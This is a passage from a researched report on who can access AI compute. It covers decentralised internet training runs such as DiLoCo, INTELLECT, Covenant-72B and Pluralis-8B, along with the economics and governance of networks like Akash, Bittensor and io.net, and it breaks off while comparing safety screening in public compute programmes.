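But users can govern a machine without voting on individual projects. Ostrom's principle concerns the rules, so users could vote on how much time to reserve for newcomers or large projects and let experts choose the projects within each group. Empire AI is well placed to test this, because its institutions have equal shares of the same machines and each runs its own selection. One institution could let its researchers elect its selection committee while another kept an appointed one, and Empire AI could then compare waiting times, unused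 hours and the range of people who got access.

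## Can computers scattered across the internet train large AI models?

Several start-ups have tried to avoid the shared site that a joint university supercomputer needs by training models on computers that stay with their owners and exchange results over the internet. The largest model they have trained this way performs about as well as a good open model from 2023. Its training used roughly a thousandth of the compute of the largest known data-centre run.

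Big AI companies use similar techniques to link their own data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls this "distributed" training and reserves "decentralised" for pools of community machines with no central coordinator. By that definition, none of the main training runs so far has been fully decentralised, because a company controlled some essential part of each one.

### Why training normally needs one building

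In ordinary large-scale training, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and processes different text. After every step, the groups average the changes they have calculated and apply the same update, which keeps the copies identical. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the number of steps in DeepSeek-V3's training at about 235,000.

A model with 10 billion parameters shows why connection speed matters. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, each exchange involves:

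10 billion × 2 bytes = 20 gigabytes = 160 gigabits

A connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 160 seconds to send that. The fastest links between servers in a data centre carry 3.2 terabits per second, according to Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, and would take a twentieth of a second. INTELLECT-1, a model of this size, needed about 23 seconds of computing per step. A run of 100,000 such steps takes just under four weeks of computing, plus the time spent sending:

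| Machines exchange results | Exchanges | Total time spent sending | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 100,000 | 185 days | 13% |
| Every 100 steps | 1,000 | 44 hours | 93% |
| Every 500 steps | 200 | 9 hours | 99% |

Real exchanges take longer because each machine also has to receive the others' results. Home connections are also slower. Epoch AI calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 at a typical upload speed of 60 megabits per second would take 5,000 years if the machines exchanged results after every step.

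Memory and reliability also favour a single site. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so chips that hold different parts of it must constantly pass intermediate results to one another. When every chip waits for all the others, one failure stops the run. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agora* that Meta's training run for Llama 3 405B, on 16,384 H100s, had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. A data centre can replace a broken chip with a spare, but a network of volunteers has to cope with machines that leave without warning.

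### How low-communication training works

The most influential way to reduce the exchanges is DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, which researchers at Google DeepMind developed (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, *DiLoCo*, 2023). A "site" can be one server or a whole data centre.

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model.
2. Each site trains its copy on its own share of the text for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others.
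3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with.
4. The sites average these differences.
5. An "outer" update applies the average to the shared copy. It also carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds, which is known as momentum.
6. Every site receives the new shared copy and starts again.

Suppose one parameter starts at 1.00, and two sites finish the round with it at 0.90 and 0.94. They lowered it by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08, so plain averaging would move the shared parameter to 0.92. If earlier rounds also lowered it, momentum lowers it a little further.

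The sites' copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the result differs from that of ordinary training. In Douillard and colleagues' main experiment, eight sites that exchanged results every 500 steps did slightly better than ordinary training with the same compute and data, reaching a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30 (perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better). Waiting 1,000 steps between exchanges made perplexity only 2.9% worse than waiting 50. But the largest model they tested had 400 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

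Developers can also shrink each exchange. INTELLECT-1 sent 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, which together with exchanging every 100 steps cut communication by a factor of 400. SparseLoCo, a more aggressive successor, sends only the 64 largest values in every block of 4,096. Each value takes 2 bits, plus 12 bits to record its position:

(4,096 × 32) ÷ (64 × 14) = 146

The message is therefore 146 times smaller than a full 32-bit one. Each site saves what it leaves out and adds it to the next round, so most of the information arrives eventually. For the 10-billion-parameter model, one upload at 1 gigabit per second would fall from 160 seconds to about two.

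Later versions of DiLoCo reduce waiting. Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues, but faster sites still have to wait for the slowest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that removes this requirement. A central program waits briefly, then merges whatever updates have arrived, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that fails can rejoin later.

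Google's tests of Decoupled DiLoCo are the best evidence that the method preserves quality. It roughly matched ordinary training in models of up to 9 billion parameters. In a simulation of 1.2 million failure-prone chips, it kept 88% of the available time productive. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports 58% for a system that can carry on with its remaining chips after a failure. That is a fairer comparison than the paper's 27% figure for conventional training, which is for a system that can't.

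Google also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second. This was a real run over long distances, but Google owned every machine and could trust them all.

### What the start-ups have trained

The FLOP figures below use the same approximation as for the European models, 6 × parameters × tokens.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | FLOP | Machines | Who could join | What stayed central |
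|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6.0 × 10²² | Up to 14 servers with 112 H100s | Approved providers | Admission |
| Consilience (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | – | Approved providers | Admission |
| INTELLECT-2 (Prime Intellect, 2025) | 32 billion; further training of an existing model | – | More than 800 | Anyone, to generate answers | All updates to the model |
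| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | Up to 20 contributors at once, each with at least eight B200s | Anyone with the hardware | Checking of updates; training as a chatbot |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 330 over the whole run, mostly consumer GPUs | Anyone whose machine passed automatic checks | Averaging and admission |

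INTELLECT-1 drew on 30 providers on three continents. At its launch, Prime Intellect said anyone could contribute resources through its platform and that it would later become easier for people to use their own hardware. In practice, the contributors were companies and individual supporters who supplied servers of H100s. The machines computed for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged results for one to seven minutes. They spent 96% of their time computing when all were in the United States and 83% when they were on several continents.

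INTELLECT-2 used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training favours the attempts that succeed. Anyone could generate answers to maths and coding problems, and Prime Intellect's trusted machines then used those answers to update the model (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-2*). Generating answers suits scattered computers well, because they can work on separate problems and use a slightly outdated copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, the outside network supplied four times as much compute as the trusted machines.

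The project started from QwQ-32B, a finished reasoning model from Alibaba, and Jaghouar and colleagues report that they improved on it. The result is evidence that decentralised training can refine an existing model, but Alibaba had already done the far larger job of training the original. Prime Intellect went back to centralised training for INTELLECT-3, a larger project of the same kind, so the INTELLECT name does not mean that a model's training was decentralised.

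Covenant-72B is the largest of these runs and the strongest case for open participation. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) counted at least 70 participants over the run, with an average of 16.9 contributing to each update. Each round had 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

Lidin and colleagues describe the connections as ordinary internet links, with upload speeds of 110 megabits per second and download speeds of 500. But by the compression arithmetic above, each participant had to upload about 16 gigabits per round, which would take 143 seconds at that speed. The numbers roughly fit if the speeds were in megabytes, which would make the connections eight times faster and more like those of a data centre. Each participant also needed eight B200s, so the run was open only to people with access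 to professional servers.

Lidin and colleagues put their model through the same tests as two earlier internet-trained models and two that other developers had trained in data centres:

| Model | Trained over | MMLU (knowledge) | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | HellaSwag (everyday situations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 32.7% | 44.8% | 70.3% |
| Consilience 40B | Internet | 24.2% | 31.1% | 63.7% |
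| Covenant-72B | Internet | 67.1% | 56.8% | 80.6% |
| LLM360 K2 65B | Data centre | 65.5% | 53.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | Data centre | 65.6% | 57.4% | 84.3% |

Consilience's MMLU score matches what random guessing would produce on four-option questions. Lidin and colleagues tested a version from the first stage of an ongoing project. But that version had already trained on 30 tokens per parameter, more than the usual rule of thumb, so a shortage of training text doesn't explain the result.

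Covenant-72B's scores show that compressed updates from strangers can produce a competent model. But the comparison with Llama 2 is generous, because Llama 2 came out in July 2023 and DeepSeek-V3 did far better on the same knowledge test by the end of 2024. Training Covenant-72B took about a thirteenth of the compute used for Apertus, the Swiss model. Isambard-AI, running at 40% of peak speed, could do Covenant-72B's training calculations in two and a half days.

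Pluralis-8B comes closest to the popular picture of home computers training a model together. A consumer GPU has too little memory to train a whole model of that size efficiently, so Pluralis split the model into seven stages and gave each machine one stage. Text passes through one machine from each stage in order, and Pluralis compresses the intermediate results roughly a hundredfold. Faster machines get more work, and the system skips any that stop responding. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times in 40 days without halting the run.

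Pluralis still had to supply a small set of its own machines. Only these averaged the updates, because a contributor who left halfway through could have spoiled the average. Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run "was not decentralized" for this reason.

The network processed about 170,000 tokens per second. That was 63% of what H100s with the same combined peak speed would achieve in a data centre, so the network did the work of about 25 H100s. Renting those for 40 days at the March 2026 price would cost about $56,000. The engineering is impressive, but a small research group with that much money could have rented the same compute without recruiting participants.

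### How a network checks strangers' work

Contributors who are paid for computing have a reason to fake the work. They could invent results, substitute a smaller model, or copy someone else's update. Repeating every calculation would catch most of this but roughly double the computation, so network developers look for checks that require less.

For INTELLECT-2, each machine stored a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it generated an answer. A trusted validator then ran the finished answer through the correct model and compared the fingerprints. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating, because a model generates one token at a time, while the validator already had all the tokens and could process them together. Making the fingerprints slowed contributors by about 1%. The network also assigned the problems, so contributors could not choose easy ones.

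The validator can save more by checking a random sample, as long as cheating costs enough. A dishonest contributor loses money on average when:

loss if caught > cost saved by cheating ÷ chance of a check

If faking a batch saves $1 and the validator checks one batch in ten, getting caught has to cost more than $10 to deter cheating. That cost can include withheld payment as well as a penalty.

Updates to a model are harder to verify, because two machines that both do the work correctly can produce different ones. Gauntlet, the system behind Covenant-72B, instead tests whether an update is useful. Its validator applies the update to the model and measures whether the model predicts a small sample of text better than before. It does this twice, once with text it assigned to that contributor and once with other text. An update trained on the assigned text should help more with that text, so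 a contributor whose update helps more with the other text gets a negative score. The system also scales down unusually large updates so that no contributor can dominate the average.

The most visible drawback of this approach is wasted work. On average, 24.4 participants submitted updates at each step and the network used 16.9 of the updates, so about 31% were wasted. Some of these failed the checks, and others were spares kept in case a participant dropped out. The validator also needs its own GPUs. INTELLECT-1 avoided most of this overhead by working with approved providers, but this gave up the open participation that many of these projects aim for.

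### How far behind the frontier these runs are

In December 2025 Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised runs had used about a thousandth as much compute as the largest frontier models. The ratio is still roughly the same. Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the decentralised Covenant-72B run used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP. The true gap is probably larger, because several leading companies no longer reveal how much compute they use.

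Epoch AI also estimated that the largest decentralised runs had grown by about 20 times a year since 2020, while frontier runs had grown by about five times a year. If both rates continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

log 1,000 ÷ log 4 ≈ 5 years

Epoch AI estimates five and a half years. However, the 2026 runs don't support the faster growth rate. A run with twenty times Consilience's training compute would use almost 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but Covenant-72B used less than twice as much as Consilience, and Pluralis-8B was much smaller. Because growth is so uneven, a single large project could restore the trend, but it would have to appear soon.

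Some of the earlier comparison was also too favourable to the networks. Epoch AI put the network that trained Covenant-72B at an effective 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, about 300 times less than a frontier data centre. But Lidin and colleagues' settings imply that 20 contributors processed 236 million tokens in each round of 1,270 seconds:

6 × 72 billion × 236 million ÷ 1,270 = 8 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

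This is about the speed of 200 H100s running at 40% of their peak. The data centre is almost 4,000 times as fast. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Atlanta site could do 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's each month. In the same time, it could instead do the calculations for almost 1,000 models like Covenant-72B.

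### Whether the gap will close

Bandwidth looks like less of an obstacle than it did a few years ago. Epoch AI argued that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger than INTELLECT-1. Covenant-72B, which is seven times larger, spent much less time communicating than INTELLECT-1 did. Epoch AI therefore considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how much quality the method loses. Epoch AI, using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), estimates that going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the compute. If the loss kept growing at that rate, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a data centre for the same result. The Decoupled DiLoCo team is more optimistic because its method compared better with ordinary training as models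 grew. However, its experiments mostly used eight sites, so they provide little evidence about training across thousands. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, which describes a method that lets sites agree only approximately, reports that DiLoCo's exchanges still involve a lot of data and can be delayed by slow machines.

Memory is a bigger problem for home computers. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a 72-billion-parameter model needs about 1.2 terabytes, most of what eight B200s can hold. Under DiLoCo, every site needs room for the whole model. Pluralis's method removes that requirement, but nobody has shown that it works for a model close to Covenant-72B's size. So far, developers have trained a fairly large model on expensive servers and a small one on consumer GPUs. Reaching the frontier with home computers would require training a large model on consumer GPUs,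 on a far larger scale than either effort.

Unreliable machines seem manageable in comparison. Pluralis found in smaller tests that training suffered only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging. But a new machine has to catch up for 500 steps before its work counts, so people who join for an hour or two may add little.

The hardest part is gathering enough chips. Epoch AI considers two precedents for how large such networks could grow. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network of that size could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4. The Bitcoin network contains about $30 billion of equipment, and the same money would buy enough AI chips to train a frontier model.

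Neither precedent is very reassuring. The Folding@home estimate assumes that every machine runs at full speed, while the machines that trained Pluralis-8B reached only about a fifth of their peak. Protein simulations also divide into separate jobs more easily than training does. Bitcoin shows that payment can attract a huge amount of hardware, but its specialised chips can't train AI models, so owners would have to buy new ones. They will do so only if training pays better than renting the chips to ordinary customers. By the usual calculation, Covenant-72B needed about 330,000 H100-hours, which would cost around $775,000 to rent. A network has to beat that price even though slower communication, checks and wasted updates add to its costs. Covenant-72B's developers had to extend the training schedule because fewer participants joined than planned.

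Epoch AI concludes that decentralised developers probably won't gather frontier amounts of compute this decade, and the 2026 results seem to strengthen that conclusion. The amount of compute at the frontier is also growing. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

Progress in low-communication training doesn't necessarily help small networks catch up, because the largest companies can use it too. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* suggests that they could train one model across several of their own sites when no single location has enough electricity. Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini model in more than one data centre, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Companies still prefer giant sites where they can get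 the power, which suggests that spreading training across distant sites still has drawbacks. But they can buy fast private links and don't have to check their own machines for faked results, so each improvement in the method is likely to help them at least as much as it helps a network of strangers.

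## Who uses and who controls decentralised compute networks?

People use pooled computers to train large models, but also to run finished models and produce 3D graphics. Both are much easier to divide into separate jobs than training is. Akash and Render, the two rental networks with the best public records, each earn less than $4 million a year from customers. Three cryptographic keys control the rules of Bittensor, the network on which Covenant AI trained Covenant-72B.

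Owners contribute their machines for different reasons. Volunteers donate computing time to a project they support. Customers pay owners in rental markets such as Akash, io.net and Render. A reward network such as Bittensor issues new digital tokens to people whose work scores well, whether or not a customer wants that work. The industry calls token-paying networks "decentralised physical infrastructure networks", or DePINs. *Are you a DePIN?* (2025) counts Akash as one, but its definition excludes volunteer projects because they pay no tokens.

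### Volunteer networks

Folding@home began at Stanford University in 2000. Scientists choose which proteins to simulate, and volunteers' computers do the calculations. Volunteers can't submit jobs of their own, so only the scientists gained compute. The network peaked in 2020, when people joined to help study the coronavirus.

Petals and AI Horde let the public use AI models. Petals came out of BigScience, the project that trained BLOOM. BLOOM's parameters take up about 350 gigabytes, so Petals splits the model across volunteers' machines, much as Pluralis later did for training. The developers reported a speed of about one word fragment per second, which is slow but just about usable for a chatbot. AI Horde's volunteers run smaller image and text models on their own machines. They earn points called kudos, which move their requests up the queue. People without kudos can use the service free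 but wait longer.

A free service is valuable to the many academics with no budget for cloud compute, but its volunteers have no obligation to users and can leave at any time.

### How a job runs on Akash

Akash is a marketplace on which data centres, and more recently individuals, rent out spare machines.

1. The customer describes the machine they need and the most they will pay.
2. Providers bid for the job, and the customer picks one.
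3. The provider runs the customer's software in containers, which keep it separate from other programs on the machine.
4. The customer pays for as long as the lease lasts.

Prices are in dollars, but since March 2026 every payment has passed through Akash's own token, AKT. Javed (2026), writing for Akash in *Q1 2026 Report*, explains that the system uses the customer's money to buy AKT, destroys those tokens, and creates ACT, a token with a fixed dollar value, to pay the provider. The provider can then exchange ACT for newly created AKT. *Akash Mainnet 17 Upgrade* (Akash Network, 2026) specifies that an outside data feed sets the exchange rate.

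Suppose a customer spends $100 when AKT costs $0.50. The system destroys 200 AKT. The effect on the total supply depends on the price when the provider cashes out:

| AKT price at that point | New AKT for the provider | Change in supply |
|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 250 | +50 |
| $0.50 | 200 | 0 |
| $0.80 | 125 | −75 |

The design protects customers and providers from swings in AKT's price, but more use won't necessarily make the token scarcer. Javed calls every workload "a deflationary event", which is true only if the token's price rises in the meantime.

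### What customers spend

Payments on Akash and Render leave records on public ledgers, so outsiders can measure use without relying on the networks' announcements. According to DefiLlama, which compiles ledger data, Render's customers spent about $2.57 million between December 2025 and November 2026, almost a third of it in October. Much of the money presumably paid for 3D graphics, Render's original business, rather than AI.

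Customers spent $253,250 on Akash leases in the first quarter of 2026, 45% less than in the previous quarter, according to figures from the research firm Messari reported in TokenPost's *Akash Activates Burn-Mint Model to Link Compute Demand With AKT Value*. The number of new leases rose by 27% to 43,540, so the average new lease brought in less than $6. Javed's report for the same quarter leads with $5 million of compute spending, which is the total since the network began. DefiLlama recorded $314,304 of fees on Akash in the 30 days to early December 2026, more than customers spent on leases in the whole first quarter.

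Figures for io.net come mostly from the company. The network had supported more than $20 million of leases by late 2025, according to MEXC's *io.net introduces Incentive Dynamic Engine to reshape decentralised AI compute incentives*. In June 2026 the company announced its largest contract so far, worth $8 million, in *io.net to burn up to 12M tokens* (2026). It expects the contract to bring in about $650,000 a month, according to AlexaBlockchain. BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services, estimates without citing a source that customers across the Bittensor network were paying $20 million a year in September 2025.

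The last column below shows how many H100s each amount would rent for the same period at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour.

| Network | Customer spending | Basis of the figure | H100s it would rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akash, latest 30 days | $314,304 | DefiLlama's compilation | 190 |
| Render, 12 months to November 2026 | $2.57 million | Public ledger | 125 |
| io.net, largest contract, per month | $650,000 | Company forecast | 380 |
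| Bittensor, per year | $20 million | Unsourced estimate | 970 |

These amounts would rent about 1,700 H100s in total, less than a third as many chips as Isambard-AI has. io.net's other customers would add to that, but probably not enough to change the comparison much.

io.net and Akash also advertise how much text their models process. Javed reports 1.7 billion tokens a day for Akash's model service on one popular platform, and io.net claims over 4 billion. Even at $1 per million tokens, a high price for many open-weight models, those volumes would bring in only about $1,700 and $4,000 a day respectively.

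### Idle GPUs during a shortage

Customers used an average of 84 of Akash's 334 GPUs (25%) in the first quarter of 2026. TokenPost puts utilisation at 33.7%, perhaps because Messari averaged daily rates. Akash Network claimed average utilisation of 60% and more than 1,000 GPUs among its milestones for 2025, but Messari's figures imply about 790 GPUs and 25% utilisation in the last quarter of that year.

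SemiAnalysis found that ordinary clouds were short of GPUs at the time. CoreWeave, a specialist GPU cloud, described its capacity as sold out in August and had $104 billion of orders waiting, according to *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity* (Gerut, 2026).

High prices don't explain why customers stayed away. Plisio's *Akash Network Explained* (2026) lists an H100 at about $1.40 an hour on Akash and $4.33 on Amazon's cloud without a long contract. Amazon is expensive, but $1.40 is also 40% below the March contract price, and Akash doesn't require a one-year commitment. Plisio, a payments company, warns that Akash's prices vary because an auction sets them.

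Quality is a more likely explanation. Overclock Labs, Akash's main developer, described three weaknesses in *Core Engineering* (2026), a funding request to token holders. Customers had no trustworthy way to tell good providers from bad ones, and couldn't be sure that a provider's hardware kept sensitive data isolated. Akash also lacked the fast links that let many servers train a model together. Overclock Labs was working on all three, but a company that needed a reliable cluster had good reason to pay more elsewhere.

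### How Bittensor sets rewards

Bittensor divides its work among 128 subnets, each devoted to a task such as generating text, training models or predicting the shapes of proteins. Lui and Sun (2025), in *Bittensor Protocol*, describe how a subnet pays its participants:

1. The subnet's owner defines the task and how to score it.
2. Participants called miners do the work.
3. Validators test the miners' work and give each miner a score.
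4. About every 72 minutes, the network combines the scores. Validators with more stake have more influence. Stake means tokens that people lock up, either their own or those that others entrust to them.
5. Miners share 41% of the subnet's rewards, validators share another 41%, and the owner gets 18%.

To stop a few validators from inflating a friend's score, the network cuts any score above the stake-weighted median to that median. Suppose one validator with 60% of the stake gives a miner 0.2, while two others with the remaining 40% give 0.8 and 0.9. The median is 0.2, so the network cuts the two higher scores to 0.2. The rule works well against a dishonest minority, but it lets a validator with most of the stake limit any miner's pay.

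Each subnet's share of Bittensor's rewards depends on investors. The 64 largest validators used to set these shares by vote. Since February 2025, each subnet has had its own token, which investors buy with TAO, Bittensor's main token. Maymin (2026), in *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets*, explains that the network first allocated rewards according to the prices of these tokens, and since November 2025 has allocated them according to how much TAO flows into each subnet. A subnet can therefore earn more by attracting investors, even if it has no customers. Maymin, a finance professor, co-owns a project on Bittensor.

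The network issues 0.5 TAO every 12 seconds, or 3,600 a day. At the March 2026 price of about $345, a day's TAO is worth roughly $1.2 million. A subnet with 1% of the rewards would receive about $12,400 a day, and its miners would share $5,100 of that.

### Income from customers and from new tokens

At that rate, Bittensor issues tokens worth about $440 million a year. If customers pay $20 million, their share of the combined income is:

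20 ÷ (20 + 440) = 4%

This figure is rough because the customer estimate is weak and the token's price changes constantly. But customers would have to spend more than 20 times as much to match the value of the new tokens, so miners' pay depends mainly on whether investors keep buying TAO.

Akash is different because customers pay its GPU providers directly. New AKT goes mostly to people who stake tokens to secure the ledger. Plisio puts issuance at about 9% a year on 292 million tokens, which comes to $16 million at the June 2026 price of $0.61. That is four times what customers would spend in a year at the latest monthly rate.

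The same imbalance affects development. In mid-2026, Overclock Labs asked Akash's community fund for $292,581 to cover one quarter's engineering, including $90,383 in case AKT's price fell. The labour alone cost about 80% of what customers spent on leases in the first quarter.

Owners of consumer GPUs on Render can also earn rewards for keeping their machines available, as well as for completing jobs, according to the Render Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Such payments help a market attract suppliers before it has enough customers, but they also encourage owners to register machines that nobody needs.

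### Who holds the votes

Many token networks let holders vote on changes, and holders with more tokens get more votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (2026) examined 52 crypto organisations of this kind. In the median organisation, the largest voter controlled 42% of the voting power that holders had delegated, and two voters together had a majority. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) finds that staking and delegation contribute to this concentration, although organisations introduced them to improve security or participation. Akash and Bittensor both use staking and delegation, though these studies don't focus on compute networks.

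Lui and Sun analysed almost two years of Bittensor ledger records from 64 subnets. In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held 90% of the stake. This figure exaggerates the inequality because miners can work without a large stake. Among validators alone, the top 1% held 66%. One person can also own several wallets, and a validator's stake may belong to many people who have delegated it. Stake was less concentrated in larger and older subnets.

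Miners' rewards also correlated more strongly with stake (0.5–0.8) than with performance scores (0.1–0.3). Lui and Sun work for FLock.io, which develops its own decentralised AI platform. Their data end the day before Bittensor introduced subnet tokens, so current figures may differ.

Control of the software is even more concentrated. According to Bittensor's documentation, upgrades depend on three keys held by the Opentensor Foundation, the organisation behind the network, and token holders have no vote on them. Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan* (2026) describes a replacement system, which the network had not adopted when the page was last updated in August 2026. The three key-holders would approve a proposal by majority. Up to 32 large investors and subnet owners would then have between 24 hours and two days to cancel it by a 51% vote, and not voting would count as consent. Miners and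 customers would have no seats of their own.

Yuma, a subsidiary of the investment company Digital Currency Group, has $200 million staked on the Bittensor network, according to Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026). TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor’s Novelty Search* reports that Jacob Steeves, Bittensor's co-founder, acknowledged that the network isn't fully decentralised when he stepped down as the foundation's chief executive.

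Akash gives token holders more power. They vote on upgrades and on spending from the community fund, and they sometimes reject proposals. In 2025, 89% voted against *Akash Adoption Lab* (2025), an 18-month marketing programme. Weeks later, 83% approved *Decentralized Cloud Foundation Operational Expenses* (2025).

Turnout seems to be falling, though. It was 91% for *Akash Mainnet 7 Upgrade* (2023), 86% for *Akash Mainnet 13 Upgrade* (2025) and 57% for *Akash Mainnet 14 Upgrade* (2025). These percentages count only staked tokens, so the 60.5 million votes for the last upgrade represented about a fifth of all AKT in circulation. They also overstate how many people took part. Holders who don't vote pass their votes to the validator they staked with, so a few large validators can produce a high turnout on their own.

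io.net has no token voting at all, according to Own Your Mind, an anonymous review site. The company decides how the market works, much as an ordinary cloud company would, but other people own the machines.

### Fake GPUs on io.net

In April 2024, io.net was preparing to distribute its first tokens, partly as a reward for connecting GPUs. Ahmad Shadid, then the chief executive, reported that about 1.8 million fake GPUs had tried to connect, according to The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem*. Critics had already questioned whether the network had as many GPUs as it advertised. Protos' *Solana project CEO says ‘sybil attackers’ gamed metric hoping for airdrop* describes two of the reported methods of faking GPUs: sellers offered virtual ones, and a leak of user IDs let people display false machines on io.net's public dashboard.

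io.net blocked the suspect devices and tightened its security. The number of active GPUs then fell from 600,000 to 10,000, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件* (2024). This doesn't mean that 590,000 were fake, because honest owners also had to update their software and restart before they could reconnect. But the advertised number didn't recover in any verified form. Own Your Mind later put the number registered at 327,000 and the number verified each day at about 6,720. The company kept its reward programme, and Shadid left shortly before the token launched.

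### The dispute between Bittensor and Covenant AI

Covenant AI trained its 72-billion-parameter model through one of Bittensor's subnets (Clark, *ImportAI 449*, 2026). On 9 April 2026 its founder, Sam Dare, announced that the company was leaving Bittensor. Dare accused Steeves of controlling the three keys and making changes without consent (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre'*, 2026). The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026) reports Steeves's reply to the more specific charges.

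| Dare's accusation | Steeves's reply |
|---|---|
| He suspended rewards to Covenant's subnets | He has no power to do so |
| He sold tokens to put pressure on the company | He sold less than 1% of what he had invested, because the subnets weren't running |
| He removed the team's control of its discussion channels | He briefly stopped Dare from deleting criticism, then restored the ability |
| He shut down the subnets' infrastructure | He didn't know what this meant |

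The first two accounts are easier to reconcile than they look. Under Bittensor's rules, selling a subnet's token reduces that subnet's rewards. Steeves acknowledged this but pointed out that anyone's sales do the same. A large investor can therefore cut a team's income by selling, without any special authority, although sales as small as those Steeves described would probably have had little effect.

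Steeves didn't answer the charge that he controlled the keys. Bittensor's documentation supports Dare's broader complaint that a very small group can change the network, but it doesn't show that Steeves directs the group.

TAO fell from $338 to about $262 by the next day. Dare also sold around 37,000 TAO, worth about $10.2 million, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's Conviction Test* (2026). Some in the community therefore saw the exit as a way to cash out, while others saw Dare as a whistleblower, according to TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026). Covenant said it would continue its work elsewhere. Steeves proposed that subnet owners lock up their tokens, which would protect investors by warning them before an owner sells but would not address the three keys.

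### When rewards make GPUs more expensive

Pearl, a newer reward network, pays its own token for matrix multiplication, the main calculation in AI models. It markets this as useful work, but a marketplace for customers' jobs is still only planned. According to *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026), the network used the equivalent of 320,000 GPUs and drew 112 megawatts.

This may have raised prices for people who rent GPUs. On Vast.ai, another rental market, cheap GPUs had cost about $0.15 an hour for six months. Within two weeks of the release of new Pearl software in May 2026, the price rose by 90% and utilisation rose from 57% to 94%. General demand for AI may also have contributed, according to the study, but the timing makes Pearl a likely cause. If so, a decentralised network made compute less accessible to the students and small developers who rent the cheapest chips.

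### Who gained access

Small developers have probably gained the most from the rental markets. They can rent a GPU for a few dollars without a long contract, and the low average value of Akash's leases suggests that many do. Artists can use Render instead of an expensive commercial service. Owners of gaming GPUs can earn money from them through Render and, since early 2026, through an Akash trial called Homenode.

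Researchers with no budget gained less, since they can't use a 40% discount. They can use the free volunteer services, but these run existing models and don't offer machines for experiments. Bittensor's miners usually have to supply their own hardware, so its rewards favour people who already have access to compute. Teams that need dozens of closely linked GPUs, or that handle confidential data, still depend mostly on ordinary clouds and public machines. In mid-2026, Overclock Labs could name only one Akash provider where its new protection for sensitive data was working.

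## What safety practices does each model apply?

Safety practices include keeping customers' data confidential, screening projects for possible misuse, and giving machine time to people who study the risks of AI. Akash was still working on confidentiality in mid-2026. Public programmes generally have detailed security rules, and some have supported valuable safety research, but their criteria for choosing projects rarely cover the harm a project could do.

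### Screening what the compute is for

None of UKRI's three criteria for Gateway applications to Britain's AIRR covers misuse. The NAIRR Pilot's first call had six criteria, covering the theme, the team's readiness and experience, the method, and the need for computing time. For its AI projects, EuroHPC JU (2024) had two independent experts score each proposal from 0 to 5 on excellence, on innovation and impact, and on implementation. A proposal needed at least 3 on each and 10 in total. An expert who noticed a danger could presumably lower the proposal's score for innovation and impact, but no criterion required the experts to look for dangers.

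Some companies skip even this review. EuroHPC JU (2025) passed applications from winners of certain European Innovation Council awards "without further evaluation", so any check for misuse had to happen during the earlier competition.

Users must also accept terms. The table compares the EuroHPC call with ACCESS's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025), University of Bristol's *Access Terms* for Isambard-AI, and the terms that Harrison published for Empire AI. ACCESS allocates time on some of the same university machines as NAIRR. A dash means the document has no such rule, although a linked policy may have one.

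| | ACCESS | Isambard-AI | EuroHPC's 2024 AI call | Empire AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
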